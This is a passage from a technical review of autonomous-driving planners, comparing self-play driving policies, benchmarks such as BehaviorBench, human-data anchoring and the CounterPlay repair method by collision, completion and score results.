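Erasing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by at most 3.9 points, while rates differed between models by up to 37 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a model plans to drive, not on what it perceives. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be, and seeing the pedestrian led to a real avoiding movement in only 15 of them. DiffusionDrive rarely hits anyone because it plans to cover half the distance a human driver would.

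Planned distance does not fully explain the differences in collision rate. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 plan similar distances, but AutoVLA's collision rate is nearly three times as high. The rank correlation between distance and collisions in the table is 0.77, and with only six models a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. SimLingo, the extreme case, was trained in a simulator but tested here on real images.

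The pattern of collisions in *Hidden Hazards* supports the same conclusion, with cars instead of pedestrians. In 99.1% of the scenes where a plan collided, the plan covered more distance than the human driver had. Most of the obstacles were stationary cars ahead that the human had stopped behind, while the model had continued towards them at its current speed.

Both studies are open-loop, so a real car might still brake after making a bad plan. Yang and colleagues checked whether their results carry over to another city by writing down seven predictions from scenes in Boston before looking at scenes in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The models ranked similarly by planned distance in both cities, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and SimLingo again collided most. However, only 60% of the exact values stayed within the ranges estimated in Boston.

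## Self-play policies tested against eight kinds of traffic

The policies described so far handle other drivers explicitly, using a belief about their style, a trained opponent, a safety margin or a forecast. In *self-play*, copies of one policy instead control all the cars in a simulated scene, and each copy learns to reach its own destination among the others, so the traffic improves as the policy does. In 2025 this approach beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks. But a policy trained only with copies of itself may have learned habits that other drivers don't share. A benchmark published in May 2026 tested for this by keeping the scenes fixed and changing what controls the other cars.

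### One network in every car

The 2025 system is GigaFlow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It simulates 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users on a randomly distorted copy of one of eight artificial maps. Every road user has its own random destinations, and its reward is, in essence, a weighted sum:

$$r_i=\sum_k c_{i,k}\,r_k$$

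Each $r_k$ is a reward or penalty for one thing, such as reaching a destination, colliding, leaving the middle of the lane, running a red light or braking harshly. The weight $c_{i,k}$ sets how much that thing matters to road user $i$. The simulator draws random weights for each road user and gives them to the network as an extra input. This is *reward conditioning*, which Lee and colleagues used with a single number at their T-junctions. One network learns to drive cautiously when the collision weight is high and to run red lights when the red-light weight is low.

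Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. Drivers receive a reward of 0.25 for reaching a waypoint and a penalty of $C(1+0.1v)$ for a collision at speed $v$ (in m/s), where $C$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, the penalty is 0.1 for a driver with $C=0.05$, less than the reward for one waypoint, and 1.8 for a driver with $C=0.9$, about the reward for seven.

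In GigaFlow, each car's policy receives its own weights and destinations but not those of other cars, so other drivers' styles and intents are hidden from it. The training amounts to the average rule from the merge example, with a random population of drivers in place of the belief. A style that one car in a thousand has makes up about a thousandth of the training experience, and nothing guards specifically against the worst driver. The network also has no memory. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users at one instant, without their accelerations, so it cannot use two seconds of a driver's behavior to revise a belief, as Bouton and colleagues' policy did. At best, it learns which actions tend to turn out well near a car with a given position and speed.

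The population may be less varied than the random weights suggest. According to *SHRED* (2026), which describes a later self-play system, GigaFlow's cars, cyclists and pedestrians all move by the same steering model and choose their goals in the same way. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen measured the variety in their own traffic. Much of it came from a small minority of careless drivers. Cars with a low weight on leaving the road did so more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference, so three quarters of the drivers were equally careful to stay on the road. Pairs in which both drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Pairs with at least one such driver made up 19% of all pairs and 49% of collisions.

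### Three million kilometres among copies

A full GigaFlow training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and costs less than $8,000 at the published rate of under $5 per million km. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without retraining, on three benchmarks with other maps and drivers.

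One of these was Waymax, which starts from recorded scenes and moves the other cars with a version of IDM. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that the policy could have avoided five. They attributed 104 to the IDM cars, some of which swerved into the ego vehicle, and 78 to scenes that started with vehicles already in contact. These are the developers' own judgments, but the collision rate is low even if all 187 are counted, at 0.42%.

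The best-known GigaFlow figure, more than 3 million km between incidents, comes from a different test, in which copies of the policy drove among one another with their weights set to favour safety and with less random disturbance than in training. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes, but they share the road with other drivers, some of them careless. The GigaFlow figure measures how rarely careful copies of one policy collide with each other.

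Sisask and colleagues could not match GigaFlow's results in unfamiliar traffic. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's, on 57 and 630 years of driving. The resulting policies collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of Waymax scenes. Both used reward conditioning, so conditioning alone does not explain GigaFlow's low collision rate.

### The eight driver conditions

GigaFlow's code is not public. The nearest open alternative is PufferDrive, a simulator fast enough for self-play on one graphics processor. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 300,000 training steps per second, which cuts training on 10,000 recorded scenes from 24 hours to about 15 minutes. Reward conditioning was still a planned feature in that version.

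Distelzweig and colleagues built their benchmark, BehaviorBench, on PufferDrive. It has two sets of 1,000 scenes each from Waymo's recorded traffic. Random1k is a random sample. For Interactive1k, they rated scenes by how many other vehicles crossed the ego vehicle's recorded path, how long a collision was less than 3 seconds away, how sharply the ego vehicle had to brake or steer near others, and how crowded the scene was. They halved the rating if the route needed no turn or lane change, then took the 1,000 highest-rated scenes.

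The policy under test drives one car, and one of eight driver conditions sets how the others behave:

- IDM drivers follow their lane and the car in front.
- Plain self-play drivers are a policy trained with PPO and a simple fixed reward, 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty for a collision or leaving the road.
- SMART drivers imitate recorded human motion.
- Replayed drivers repeat their recorded paths and cannot react.
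- Aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are a single reward-conditioned network with three settings. Speeding costs the aggressive driver a penalty only above 45 m/s, and tailgating only when a crash is less than 1 second away. The cautious driver's limits are 10 m/s and 8 seconds, and the normal driver's are 20 m/s and 3 seconds.
- In mixed traffic, all three of these styles share the road.

The conditions vary driving style. No condition fixes a particular intent, such as refusing to yield, though the styles make some intents more likely.

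### A score that rewards tidy driving

BehaviorBench multiplies three pass-or-fail checks by a measure of driving quality:

$$\text{score}=(1-F)(1-O)\,G\times\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}}+0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}}+0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\big)$$

$F$ is 1 if the ego vehicle causes a collision, $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches its goal. Each is otherwise 0, so a single failure makes the score zero. $S_{\text{comfort}}$ falls with harsh acceleration, $S_{\text{alignment}}$ is the share of time the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction, and $S_{\text{centre}}$ falls with distance from the middle of the lane.

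The formula does not penalize the ego vehicle for a collision that is not its fault, but any contact ends the episode. An ego vehicle hit from behind therefore still scores zero, because it hasn't reached its goal.

The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100, with the interactive scenes first and the random scenes second. PDM is a rule-based planner that won the 2023 challenge on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city driving. It assumes other vehicles will keep their speed for 4 seconds, compares 15 speed plans and follows the best. It cannot change lanes. The hybrid planner combines PDM with the self-play policy.

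| Other drivers | PDM | Self-play | SMART | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 24.1 / 63.9 | 45.1 / 58.1 | 28.1 / 48.1 | 57.1 / 69.1 |
| Self-play | 29.2 / 67.1 | 59.5 / 64.6 | 33.8 / 48.5 | 74.0 / 75.4 |
| SMART | 30.4 / 61.1 | 47.2 / 56.8 | 36.8 / 46.6 | 62.9 / 68.2 |
| Replayed | 20.7 / 56.9 | 37.1 / 53.4 | 38.3 / 50.1 | 52.4 / 65.1 |
| Aggressive | 20.8 / 55.4 | 46.5 / 58.0 | 23.7 / 41.7 | 53.2 / 63.3 |
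| Normal | 14.0 / 53.6 | 42.6 / 55.3 | 18.8 / 38.9 | 47.0 / 61.7 |
| Cautious | 8.4 / 47.7 | 40.1 / 52.3 | 10.0 / 32.9 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
| Mixed | 12.7 / 51.6 | 42.6 / 55.4 | 14.9 / 36.6 | 44.9 / 60.3 |

On interactive scenes, the self-play policy scores 59.45 against other self-play drivers, 45.08 against IDM drivers and 37.07 against replayed humans. It beats PDM in all eight conditions, partly because the scenes were selected to favour turns and lane changes, and PDM can't change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues write that, excluding the hybrid, the self-play policy scored highest in every condition. In their table, SMART is slightly ahead with replayed drivers, at 38.29, but the self-play score varied by about 3 points between training runs, so that comparison is a tie.

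PDM does better on random scenes, where it leads the self-play policy in four conditions (IDM, self-play, SMART and replay) and trails in the four with reward-conditioned drivers. Its lead comes from the quality part of the formula. In IDM traffic, one self-play run reached its goal in 92.2% of random scenes and PDM in 67.7%, with at-fault collisions in 1.4% and 1.2% of scenes, respectively. PDM scored about 0.94 per arrival, compared with 0.65 for the self-play policy, whose training reward did not cover comfort or lane position. The self-play policy would rank higher if the main criterion were arriving without a crash.

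### Self-play drivers are easy company

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play policy overfits to its training opponents. The next table shows the collision and arrival rates behind the interactive scores, all from a single run. Each cell gives the percentage of scenes with an at-fault collision, then the percentage in which the car reached its goal.

| Other drivers | PDM | Self-play | SMART | Hybrid |
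|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.9 / 30.6 | 0.5 / 96.9 | 3.5 / 41.2 | 0.3 / 95.3 |
| IDM | 1.7 / 24.8 | 4.0 / 80.2 | 14.3 / 34.0 | 0.8 / 76.7 |
| Cautious | 6.9 / 8.7 | 5.1 / 69.6 | 35.7 / 12.0 | 3.6 / 60.1 |
| Replayed | 3.1 / 21.2 | 21.2 / 63.7 | 8.7 / 46.4 | 11.5 / 70.2 |

The self-play policy causes a collision in 5 of 1,000 scenes in self-play traffic and in 40 of 1,000 in IDM traffic, a gap far too large to be chance. But SMART, which never trained with self-play drivers, also crashes a quarter as often among them as among IDM drivers. On interactive scenes, moving from IDM to self-play traffic raises the scores of PDM, SMART and a plain IDM planner by 5 to 6 points each, and the self-play policy's by 14. So at least part of the gap arises because self-play traffic is easier for all four planners, and only the rest comes from the self-play policy's familiarity with it.

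One possible reason is that BehaviorBench removes a car from the scene once it reaches its goal, so self-play drivers hurry to their goals and disappear, while cautious drivers stay in the way. Every planner scored lowest with cautious traffic on random scenes, as did all but the self-play policy on interactive scenes. In one example, a cautious driver stayed stopped at the entrance to a junction for all 3 seconds, although the human driver in the recording entered at once and crossed. SMART caused a collision in 35.7% of interactive scenes with cautious drivers, probably because it predicted that they would move as people do. An uncertainty set that contains only drivers more aggressive than usual would miss this problem.

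### Collisions with cars that cannot react

The self-play policy does worst in replay, where it causes a collision in 21.2% of interactive scenes. If the policy reaches a junction two seconds earlier than the original driver did, the recorded cars drive as though the space were empty.

The at-fault rule removes only some of these collisions. It doesn't count a collision when a recorded car runs into the ego vehicle from behind, but it does when a recorded car cuts in just ahead and the ego vehicle hits it. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes cut-ins so abrupt that almost no physically possible response would avoid contact. Replay also hurts the policy's results in scenes where it is not at fault. In 14.3% of the interactive scenes, the policy did not reach its goal, cause a collision or leave the road, so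 either it ran out of time or another car hit it.

Replay inflates collision rates more for policies that drive unlike the original driver. SMART, which imitates human driving and stays closer to the recorded positions, caused fewer collisions with replayed cars than with IDM cars (8.7% against 14.3%). The replay condition therefore partly measures how closely a policy follows the original driver's path and timing. A high collision rate under replay may mean that the policy drives in ways people wouldn't expect, but it doesn't show that the policy would hit people who can see it and brake.

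### A hundred billion steps

More training did not close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues tested saved versions of the policy from throughout a training run of 100 billion steps. Among self-play drivers, every version had an at-fault collision rate close to zero. Among IDM drivers, the rate stayed about ten times higher and did not fall steadily with more training.

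A heavier collision penalty did not close the gap between the two kinds of traffic. Under the simple reward, a collision at 5 m/s subtracts 1 and arriving adds 1. Ignoring discounting, a car with no other way of arriving gains by going whenever the risk of a crash is below one half. The more complex reward used to train a second policy subtracts 3.5 for the same collision, which lowers that threshold to about 22%, but this policy showed a larger gap.

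Distelzweig and colleagues call GigaFlow's reward conditioning a "compelling solution" to the problem, but their own data give it little support at the scale they tested. Their reward-conditioned network trained for 100 billion steps, as did the plain policy. With its normal setting, it caused a collision in 3.7% of interactive scenes with IDM drivers, compared with 4.0% for the plain policy, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 1,000 scenes. GigaFlow trained for ten times as many steps, with a network about ten times larger and random noise in what its cars observe and how they move, and any of these could matter. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that GigaFlow's policy mastered many skills only after 100 billion to 1 trillion steps. That policy isn't among the planners in BehaviorBench, so nobody has compared the two directly. *TerraZero* (2026), a newer self-play system,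 cites some of the scores that Distelzweig and colleagues published but does not run their tests.

### A planner that asks the self-play policy for help

The hybrid planner uses PDM whenever PDM has a workable plan. If every one of PDM's 15 plans would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the planner simulates the self-play policy's eight highest-ranked actions for 1 second each. It then carries out the one that scores best on the benchmark's formula.

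The hybrid has the highest score in every condition except cautious traffic on interactive scenes, where it scores 39.1 and the self-play policy scores 40.1. In interactive IDM traffic, the hybrid has an at-fault collision rate of 0.8%, compared with 4.0% for the self-play policy, but it reaches its goal slightly less often. Its 12-point lead in score in that traffic comes from better driving quality, as expected, since it chooses its fallback actions with the same formula used to score it.

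Across three training runs, the hybrid's interactive scores have standard deviations of 2.1 to 5.6 points, larger than the self-play policy's in every condition. With replayed drivers, it scores 52.4 with a standard deviation of 5.6. Its lead of 2.3 points in mixed traffic is smaller than its standard deviation of 4.1 points there, so three runs are too few to tell whether the lead is real. On random scenes, the standard deviations are only 0.7 to 1.3 points and the leads are clear.

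Simulating the fallback actions over a short horizon gave the best interactive score, which declined beyond 1 second. Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed forecasts, in which the other cars never respond to the ego vehicle. Over a longer horizon, these forecasts make the planner too cautious in crowded scenes.

On nuPlan's standard test, the hybrid scored 92.49 and PDM 92.13, while the self-play policy scored only 67.24. Adding the policy therefore barely helped on routine driving. On 80 hand-made scenes from interPlan, a harder test, the three scored between 41.7 and 43.2, too close to rank.

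### How realistic the simulated drivers are

BehaviorBench also rates its simulated drivers for realism, using a measure from a public Waymo challenge. The simulator runs each scene 32 times for about 8 seconds and compares the runs with the recording on features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other vehicles, collisions and leaving the road. On the interactive scenes, cars that move at random score 0.41, the plain self-play drivers 0.64 and the reward-conditioned ones 0.68 to 0.69. IDM scores 0.67 and SMART 0.74.

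Simulated drivers with the same overall realism score can behave very differently. Aggressive and cautious drivers both score 0.68, although the aggressive ones end up 5.4 m from the recorded positions on average and the cautious ones 14.1 m. The cautious drivers lose points for driving far too slowly and gain them for rarely colliding, and the two nearly cancel out. The score therefore doesn't show whether a simulated driver yields as often as a person would, which matters most in a merge.

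A realistic driver isn't necessarily a competent one. SMART is the most realistic of the models, but it causes more collisions with IDM drivers than any other planner in the benchmark. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested GigaFlow's policy on the Waymo challenge, where it scored 0.62. That test used different scenes, so the score doesn't show that GigaFlow ranks below the plain self-play drivers.

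### Relying on the other car to sort it out

Sisask and colleagues examined individual failures of their self-play policies and reported in August 2026 that the policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In CARLA simulator tests, the policy would pull out to pass a vehicle ahead while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but neither moved to clear the blockage, and the ego vehicle stayed stuck. In training, the other car would have been a copy of the policy, with its own incentive to get unstuck.

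Sisask and colleagues also tested 63 junctions and roundabouts where a car on a side road had to give way to one on the main road, and the two would have met if neither changed speed. No collisions occurred, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one case. The policy had learned to decide who goes first by position and speed instead of right of way. This works well between copies of the policy, but a human on the main road would usually expect the other car to wait.

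Some failures came from the reward, which penalized the policy for crossing the stop line at a red light. That line covers only the lane entering the junction, and in about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, the car drove around it through the oncoming lane. They also found that the policy stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it drove through in front of them in 15% of cases.

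The policies also observe other vehicles perfectly, which no real sensor allows. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses part of this problem by extending self-play to camera images and adapting the resulting policies to real-world recordings.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues kept the reward simple and added a little human data to correct such habits. They first trained a network to imitate human drivers, using short clips of people driving Waymo's cars. They then froze this *anchor* and trained a self-play policy from scratch, with a penalty for departing from it:

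$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{o}\Big[\sum_a\tau(a\mid o)\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\Big]$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual training loss, $\tau(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor takes action $a$ after observing $o$, and $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the policy's probability of doing the same. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075. The sum, known as the *KL divergence*, is zero if the anchor and the policy agree. If the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, a policy with those probabilities reversed has a divergence of $0.8\ln 9\approx1.76$. The penalty applies in the situations the policy gets into, including ones the human clips don't show.

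Each policy trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and was tested on 10,000 new Waymo scenes with replayed traffic. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each outcome. The first collision column counts every contact, whoever caused it.

| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
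| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving, at-fault collisions fell from 2.1% to between 0.6% and 0.7%. SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving and fine-tuned in simulation, caused a collision in 1.6% of scenes and succeeded in only 65.4%. But the policy with 30 minutes of data left the road more often than plain self-play, which offset its drop in collisions and left its success rate no higher. The table shows the best policies at each data scale, and the published settings list one random seed, so the results do not show how much separate training runs would differ.

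The remaining crashes also appear to be milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, these percentages match 20 of 86 crashes and 1 of 51, while the same table lists 213 and 62 crashes. The average impact reported for plain self-play, 2.10 m/s, is also too low for a group with so many hard impacts. A drop is believable, but its size is uncertain.

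Part of the improvement may come from driving more slowly. The anchored policies took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for plain self-play policies. Discounting rewards arriving early, as in Bouton and colleagues' merging task, and the anchor pulls the policy back towards a human pace. The anchored policy also kept larger gaps and gave way more often at junctions, and its realism score rose from 0.68 to 0.725. Using more than 30 minutes of data did not raise it further.

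A policy can also have a low collision rate with replayed drivers without learning to cooperate. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained another set of policies directly against replayed traffic. These policies caused a collision in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with replayed cars, a lower rate than the anchored policies had, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Like the self-play policy in BehaviorBench, they had adapted to the traffic they trained with.

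An earlier system, *SPACeR* (2025), also anchored self-play to human driving, but used a much larger imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The 2026 result suggests that far less human data is enough for the reduction in collisions, provided that the simulator has many different roads. The policy anchored to 30 minutes of human data caused a collision in 14% of replay tests when trained on only 10 scenes, compared with 0.7% when trained on 50,000.

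The anchor helps less when the other drivers aren't recordings. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the anchor with 30 minutes of data cut the at-fault collision rate from 4.9% to 2.6% with replayed drivers, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% with IDM drivers. With 3 hours of data, the rate with IDM drivers was 3.6%, which is not measurably better than 3.8%.

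## Repairing hesitation without adding collisions

Reward conditioning lets one self-play network drive in many styles, but it does not stop the network from waiting too long. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) started from a reward-conditioned policy trained for 100 billion steps with BehaviorBench's recipe. They set it to the benchmark's "normal" style and ran it through the 1,000 interactive scenes in each of the eight driver conditions. The policy completed 68.4% of the 8,000 runs and timed out in 23.1%. It caused a collision in 3.8% and was in a collision that was not its fault in 4.5%.

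Time-outs therefore make up almost three quarters of its failures. An episode lasts 9.1 seconds, so a car that needs ten seconds to find a gap fails. But the goals come from recorded drives, so the human drivers presumably reached them in time. Wei and colleagues wanted to remove this hesitation with 1 billion more training steps, 1% of the original training, without making the car more dangerous.

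### What a crash costs in each style

Part of the hesitation comes from the reward weights. In Distelzweig and colleagues' recipe, arriving adds 1 to the reward and a collision at speed $v$ subtracts $\alpha+0.1v$, where $\alpha$ is 3 in the normal and cautious styles and 0.3 in the aggressive one. The penalty for a crash at 5 m/s is therefore 3.5 in the normal style and 0.8 in the aggressive one.

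Ignoring the smaller rewards, if a car has one last chance to go, going raises its expected reward when the risk of a crash is below 22% in the normal style or 56% in the aggressive one, so an aggressive car takes gaps that a normal car refuses. A cautious car also loses 0.1 of reward for every tenth of a second in which it is less than 8 seconds from hitting the car ahead, so one second of this cancels the reward for arriving.

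### Going back and trying another style

During ordinary self-play, the simulator saves the whole scene every half second, including each car's memory and reward weights. When a car fails, CounterPlay returns to one of these saved moments and lets the car try again. It chooses the moment by the critic's estimate of the return, which must be at least

$$V_{\text{thr}}=V_{\max}-\rho\,(V_{\max}-V_f)$$

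where $V_{\max}$ is the highest estimate in the last few seconds before the failure, $V_f$ is the estimate at the failure, and $\rho$ is 0.5. If the estimate peaked at 0.8 and had dropped to 0.2 by the end, the threshold is 0.5. CounterPlay picks the latest saved moment at or above the threshold, which is roughly the last time the policy still expected things to go well.

Going back a fixed amount of time before the failure worked less well than letting the critic choose how far to go back. The final policy scored 66.6 with the critic's choice, compared with 62.8 for going back 1 second, 65.2 for 3 seconds and 64.6 for 5 seconds.

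From the chosen moment, the simulator runs the scene six times. The car keeps its original style in one run. In each of the other five, it uses one of the cautious, normal and aggressive styles or the two midpoints between them. The goal and the deadline stay the same, and the other cars keep their own styles and react to the car.

All six runs use the same random numbers to turn each driver's action probabilities into actions. If the number is 0.4, for example, a driver with a 0.3 probability of going waits, while one with a 0.6 probability goes. Differences between the runs are therefore due more to driving style than to luck.

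A retry qualifies only if the car reaches its goal without a collision or leaving the road, and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road unless it did so at least as early in the original-style run. Among the qualifying retries, CounterPlay selects the one in which the fewest other vehicles crash or leave the road, breaking ties by earliest arrival. It then repeats the selected retry and the original-style run with new random numbers, and discards the retry if it fails the same tests.

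About 41% of searches found a qualifying retry, and 88% of those retries passed the repeat run. Those that passed are probably the more reliable ones, but up to about one in eight might still fail a third run.

This filter can still teach the policy to hurry unnecessarily. The original style is also retried with new random numbers and may succeed where it first failed by chance, but another style can still win by arriving sooner. Wei and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

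Finally, the policy learns to imitate the successful retries while set to its normal style:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+0.5\;\mathbb E\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid o,w^*)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o,w_{\text{normal}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is a frozen copy of the policy, $w^*$ the reward weights of the winning style, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training. The KL divergence measures disagreement, as it did in the human anchor. If an aggressive retry got the car through a junction, the policy learns to drive aggressively at similar junctions even in its normal style, while ordinary self-play continues to train that style elsewhere.

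Changing the driving style on a retry matters most. The final score was only 59.8 when retries kept the failed attempt's style, compared with 66.6 with all five styles. Using only the aggressive style for retries scored nearly as well, at 65.8, but the car caused collisions in 3.06% of runs, versus 2.57% with all five.

With normal retries alone, the score fell 4 points below the starting policy's, to 54.2. This is hard to explain because the teacher and the learner in that version are nearly the same network in the same style, so imitation should have changed little.

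### Score and collisions move separately

Wei and colleagues compared CounterPlay with further ordinary self-play and with two simpler ways of shifting the policy's style. "Aggressive imitation" trains the normal setting to copy the aggressive one everywhere, without searching for failures, and "cautious imitation" does the same with the cautious style. Each cell shows the score, then the percentage of runs with an at-fault collision. Figures are averaged over the eight driver conditions on the interactive scenes and, except for the starting policy, over three training runs.

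| Policy | Set to normal | Halfway | Set to aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.53 / 3.75 | 64.21 / 4.03 | 69.85 / 4.38 |
| Further self-play | 58.69 / 2.17 | 64.73 / 2.75 | 69.49 / 3.12 |
| Aggressive imitation | 65.44 / 4.46 | 70.07 / 4.62 | 66.22 / 5.08 |
| Cautious imitation | 61.18 / 1.86 | 65.83 / 1.90 | 68.94 / 2.20 |
| CounterPlay | 66.61 / 2.57 | 73.55 / 1.79 | 73.60 / 1.92 |

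At the normal setting, further self-play cut at-fault collisions by more than 40%, but the score barely changed, so a reader looking only at the score would miss the improvement. Wei and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes implies that the share of completed runs rose only from 68.4% to about 68.6%. Other failures, which also score zero, therefore offset almost all of the avoided collisions.

Eight other methods of further training, including an adaptation of Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues' human anchor, also finished within half a point of the starting policy. Wei and colleagues give no collision rates for these eight, so some may have made the car safer in ways the score doesn't show.

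Switching the starting policy to its aggressive setting raises its score by 11 points, more than CounterPlay gains at the normal setting, but adds 6 at-fault collisions per 1,000 runs. CounterPlay's score of 66.61 is therefore lower than the aggressive starting policy's, but its collision rate is 2.57%, compared with 4.38%.

At the normal setting, CounterPlay caused slightly more collisions than further self-play (2.57% against 2.17%). The standard deviations across training runs are 0.29 and 0.14 points, so three runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real. CounterPlay's result is stronger at the halfway setting, where it has a higher score than every other method at any setting and a collision rate as low as any. The imitation step trained only the normal setting, so the improvement carried over to the other two settings through the shared network.

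CounterPlay completed 79.0% of runs at the normal setting. It completed 45.9% of the runs in which the starting policy had timed out, compared with 4.9% for further self-play, and this added 10.6 points to its completion rate. Completing runs in which the starting policy had collided added another 3.2 points. CounterPlay failed in 4.9% of the runs that the starting policy had completed, which took away 3.4 points.

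CounterPlay repaired 38% of the collisions that were not the starting policy's fault, so hesitation may have caused some of them. But Wei and colleagues do not report CounterPlay's total rate of no-fault collisions. A more assertive car might avoid some of these and provoke others, for instance when it pulls out and another car hits its side.

The car also left the road more often, in 0.67% of runs compared with about 0.2% for the starting policy.

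### Gains by kind of driver

The next table gives the interactive scores at the normal setting. The last two columns show how much CounterPlay gained over further self-play and over the starting policy.

| Other drivers | Starting policy | Further self-play | CounterPlay | Gain over further self-play | Gain over start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 49.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Self-play | 66.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
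| SMART | 59.0 | 56.8 | 65.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Replayed | 55.7 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Aggressive | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Normal | 60.6 | 61.9 | 70.2 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Cautious | 49.4 | 51.0 | 56.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Mixed | 59.3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

The gain over further self-play is smallest in cautious traffic (5.7 points) and largest with replayed human drivers (10.0 points). A cautious driver may stay stopped at the entrance to a junction for a whole episode, and then no driving style gets the ego vehicle past.

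The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers, and the mixture of them, all use the network that CounterPlay started from, so in half of the conditions the policy drives among versions of its starting network. This familiarity probably helps. Before any repair, the starting policy trailed Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid planner with IDM, self-play and SMART drivers, but led it by 10 to 15 points in the four kinds of traffic that its own network produces.

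CounterPlay improves on the starting policy about equally with familiar and unfamiliar drivers, by an average of 8.2 points with the policy's own family and 8.0 with the other four conditions. This does not support Wei and colleagues' view that CounterPlay copes better with unfamiliar drivers, which they base on its larger gains over further self-play outside this family. The two comparisons differ because further self-play lost about 2 points with self-play, SMART and replayed drivers and gained 1 to 2 points with the rest. Similar gains with familiar and unfamiliar drivers are still a good result for a method that trained only among copies of itself.

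On the 1,000 random scenes, CounterPlay scored 75.9 on average, compared with 66.8 for the starting policy and 68.2 for further self-play, and it repaired 67.3% of the time-outs. Wei and colleagues claim the best scores to date in every condition, but on interactive scenes with self-play drivers, CounterPlay only tied the hybrid planner's earlier score of 74.0.

### When a crash and a time-out both score zero

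BehaviorBench scores a run zero whether it ends in a crash or a time-out. A policy that maximised this score would therefore pull out just before time ran out, even with a 95% risk of a crash, because any chance of success is better than the certain zero for waiting. CounterPlay does not train on this score, and its training reward does penalise collisions, but researchers who choose between policies by score still treat a crash as no worse than a time-out.

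To see how much this matters, suppose that each at-fault collision also cancels the credit for $k$ perfect drives:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{score}-k\times\text{at-fault collision rate (\%)}$$

The benchmark's own rule is $k=0$. The table applies other values to Wei and colleagues' figures.

| Policy and setting | $k=0$ | $k=5$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterPlay, halfway | 73.6 | 64.6 | 37.8 |
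| Starting policy, aggressive | 69.9 | 48.0 | −17.8 |
| CounterPlay, normal | 66.6 | 53.8 | 15.2 |
| Cautious imitation, normal | 61.2 | 51.9 | 24.0 |
| Further self-play, normal | 58.7 | 47.8 | 15.3 |
| Starting policy, normal | 58.5 | 39.8 | −16.5 |

CounterPlay at the normal setting beats the aggressive starting policy once the penalty for a crash exceeds the score from about 1.8 perfect drives. Cautious imitation overtakes it when the penalty exceeds about 7.6 perfect drives, and further self-play at about 20. CounterPlay at the halfway setting leads in every column, though its margin on collisions is small. Wei and colleagues measured all the settings on the test scenes, so choosing the best one afterwards slightly overstates its performance.

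A policy for real use would need a much lower collision rate than any of these. A crash on a real road is far worse than 20 drives that arrive a few seconds late, and at values of $k$ high enough to reflect that, the ranking depends almost entirely on collisions. The score is still useful for comparing policies that crash equally often.

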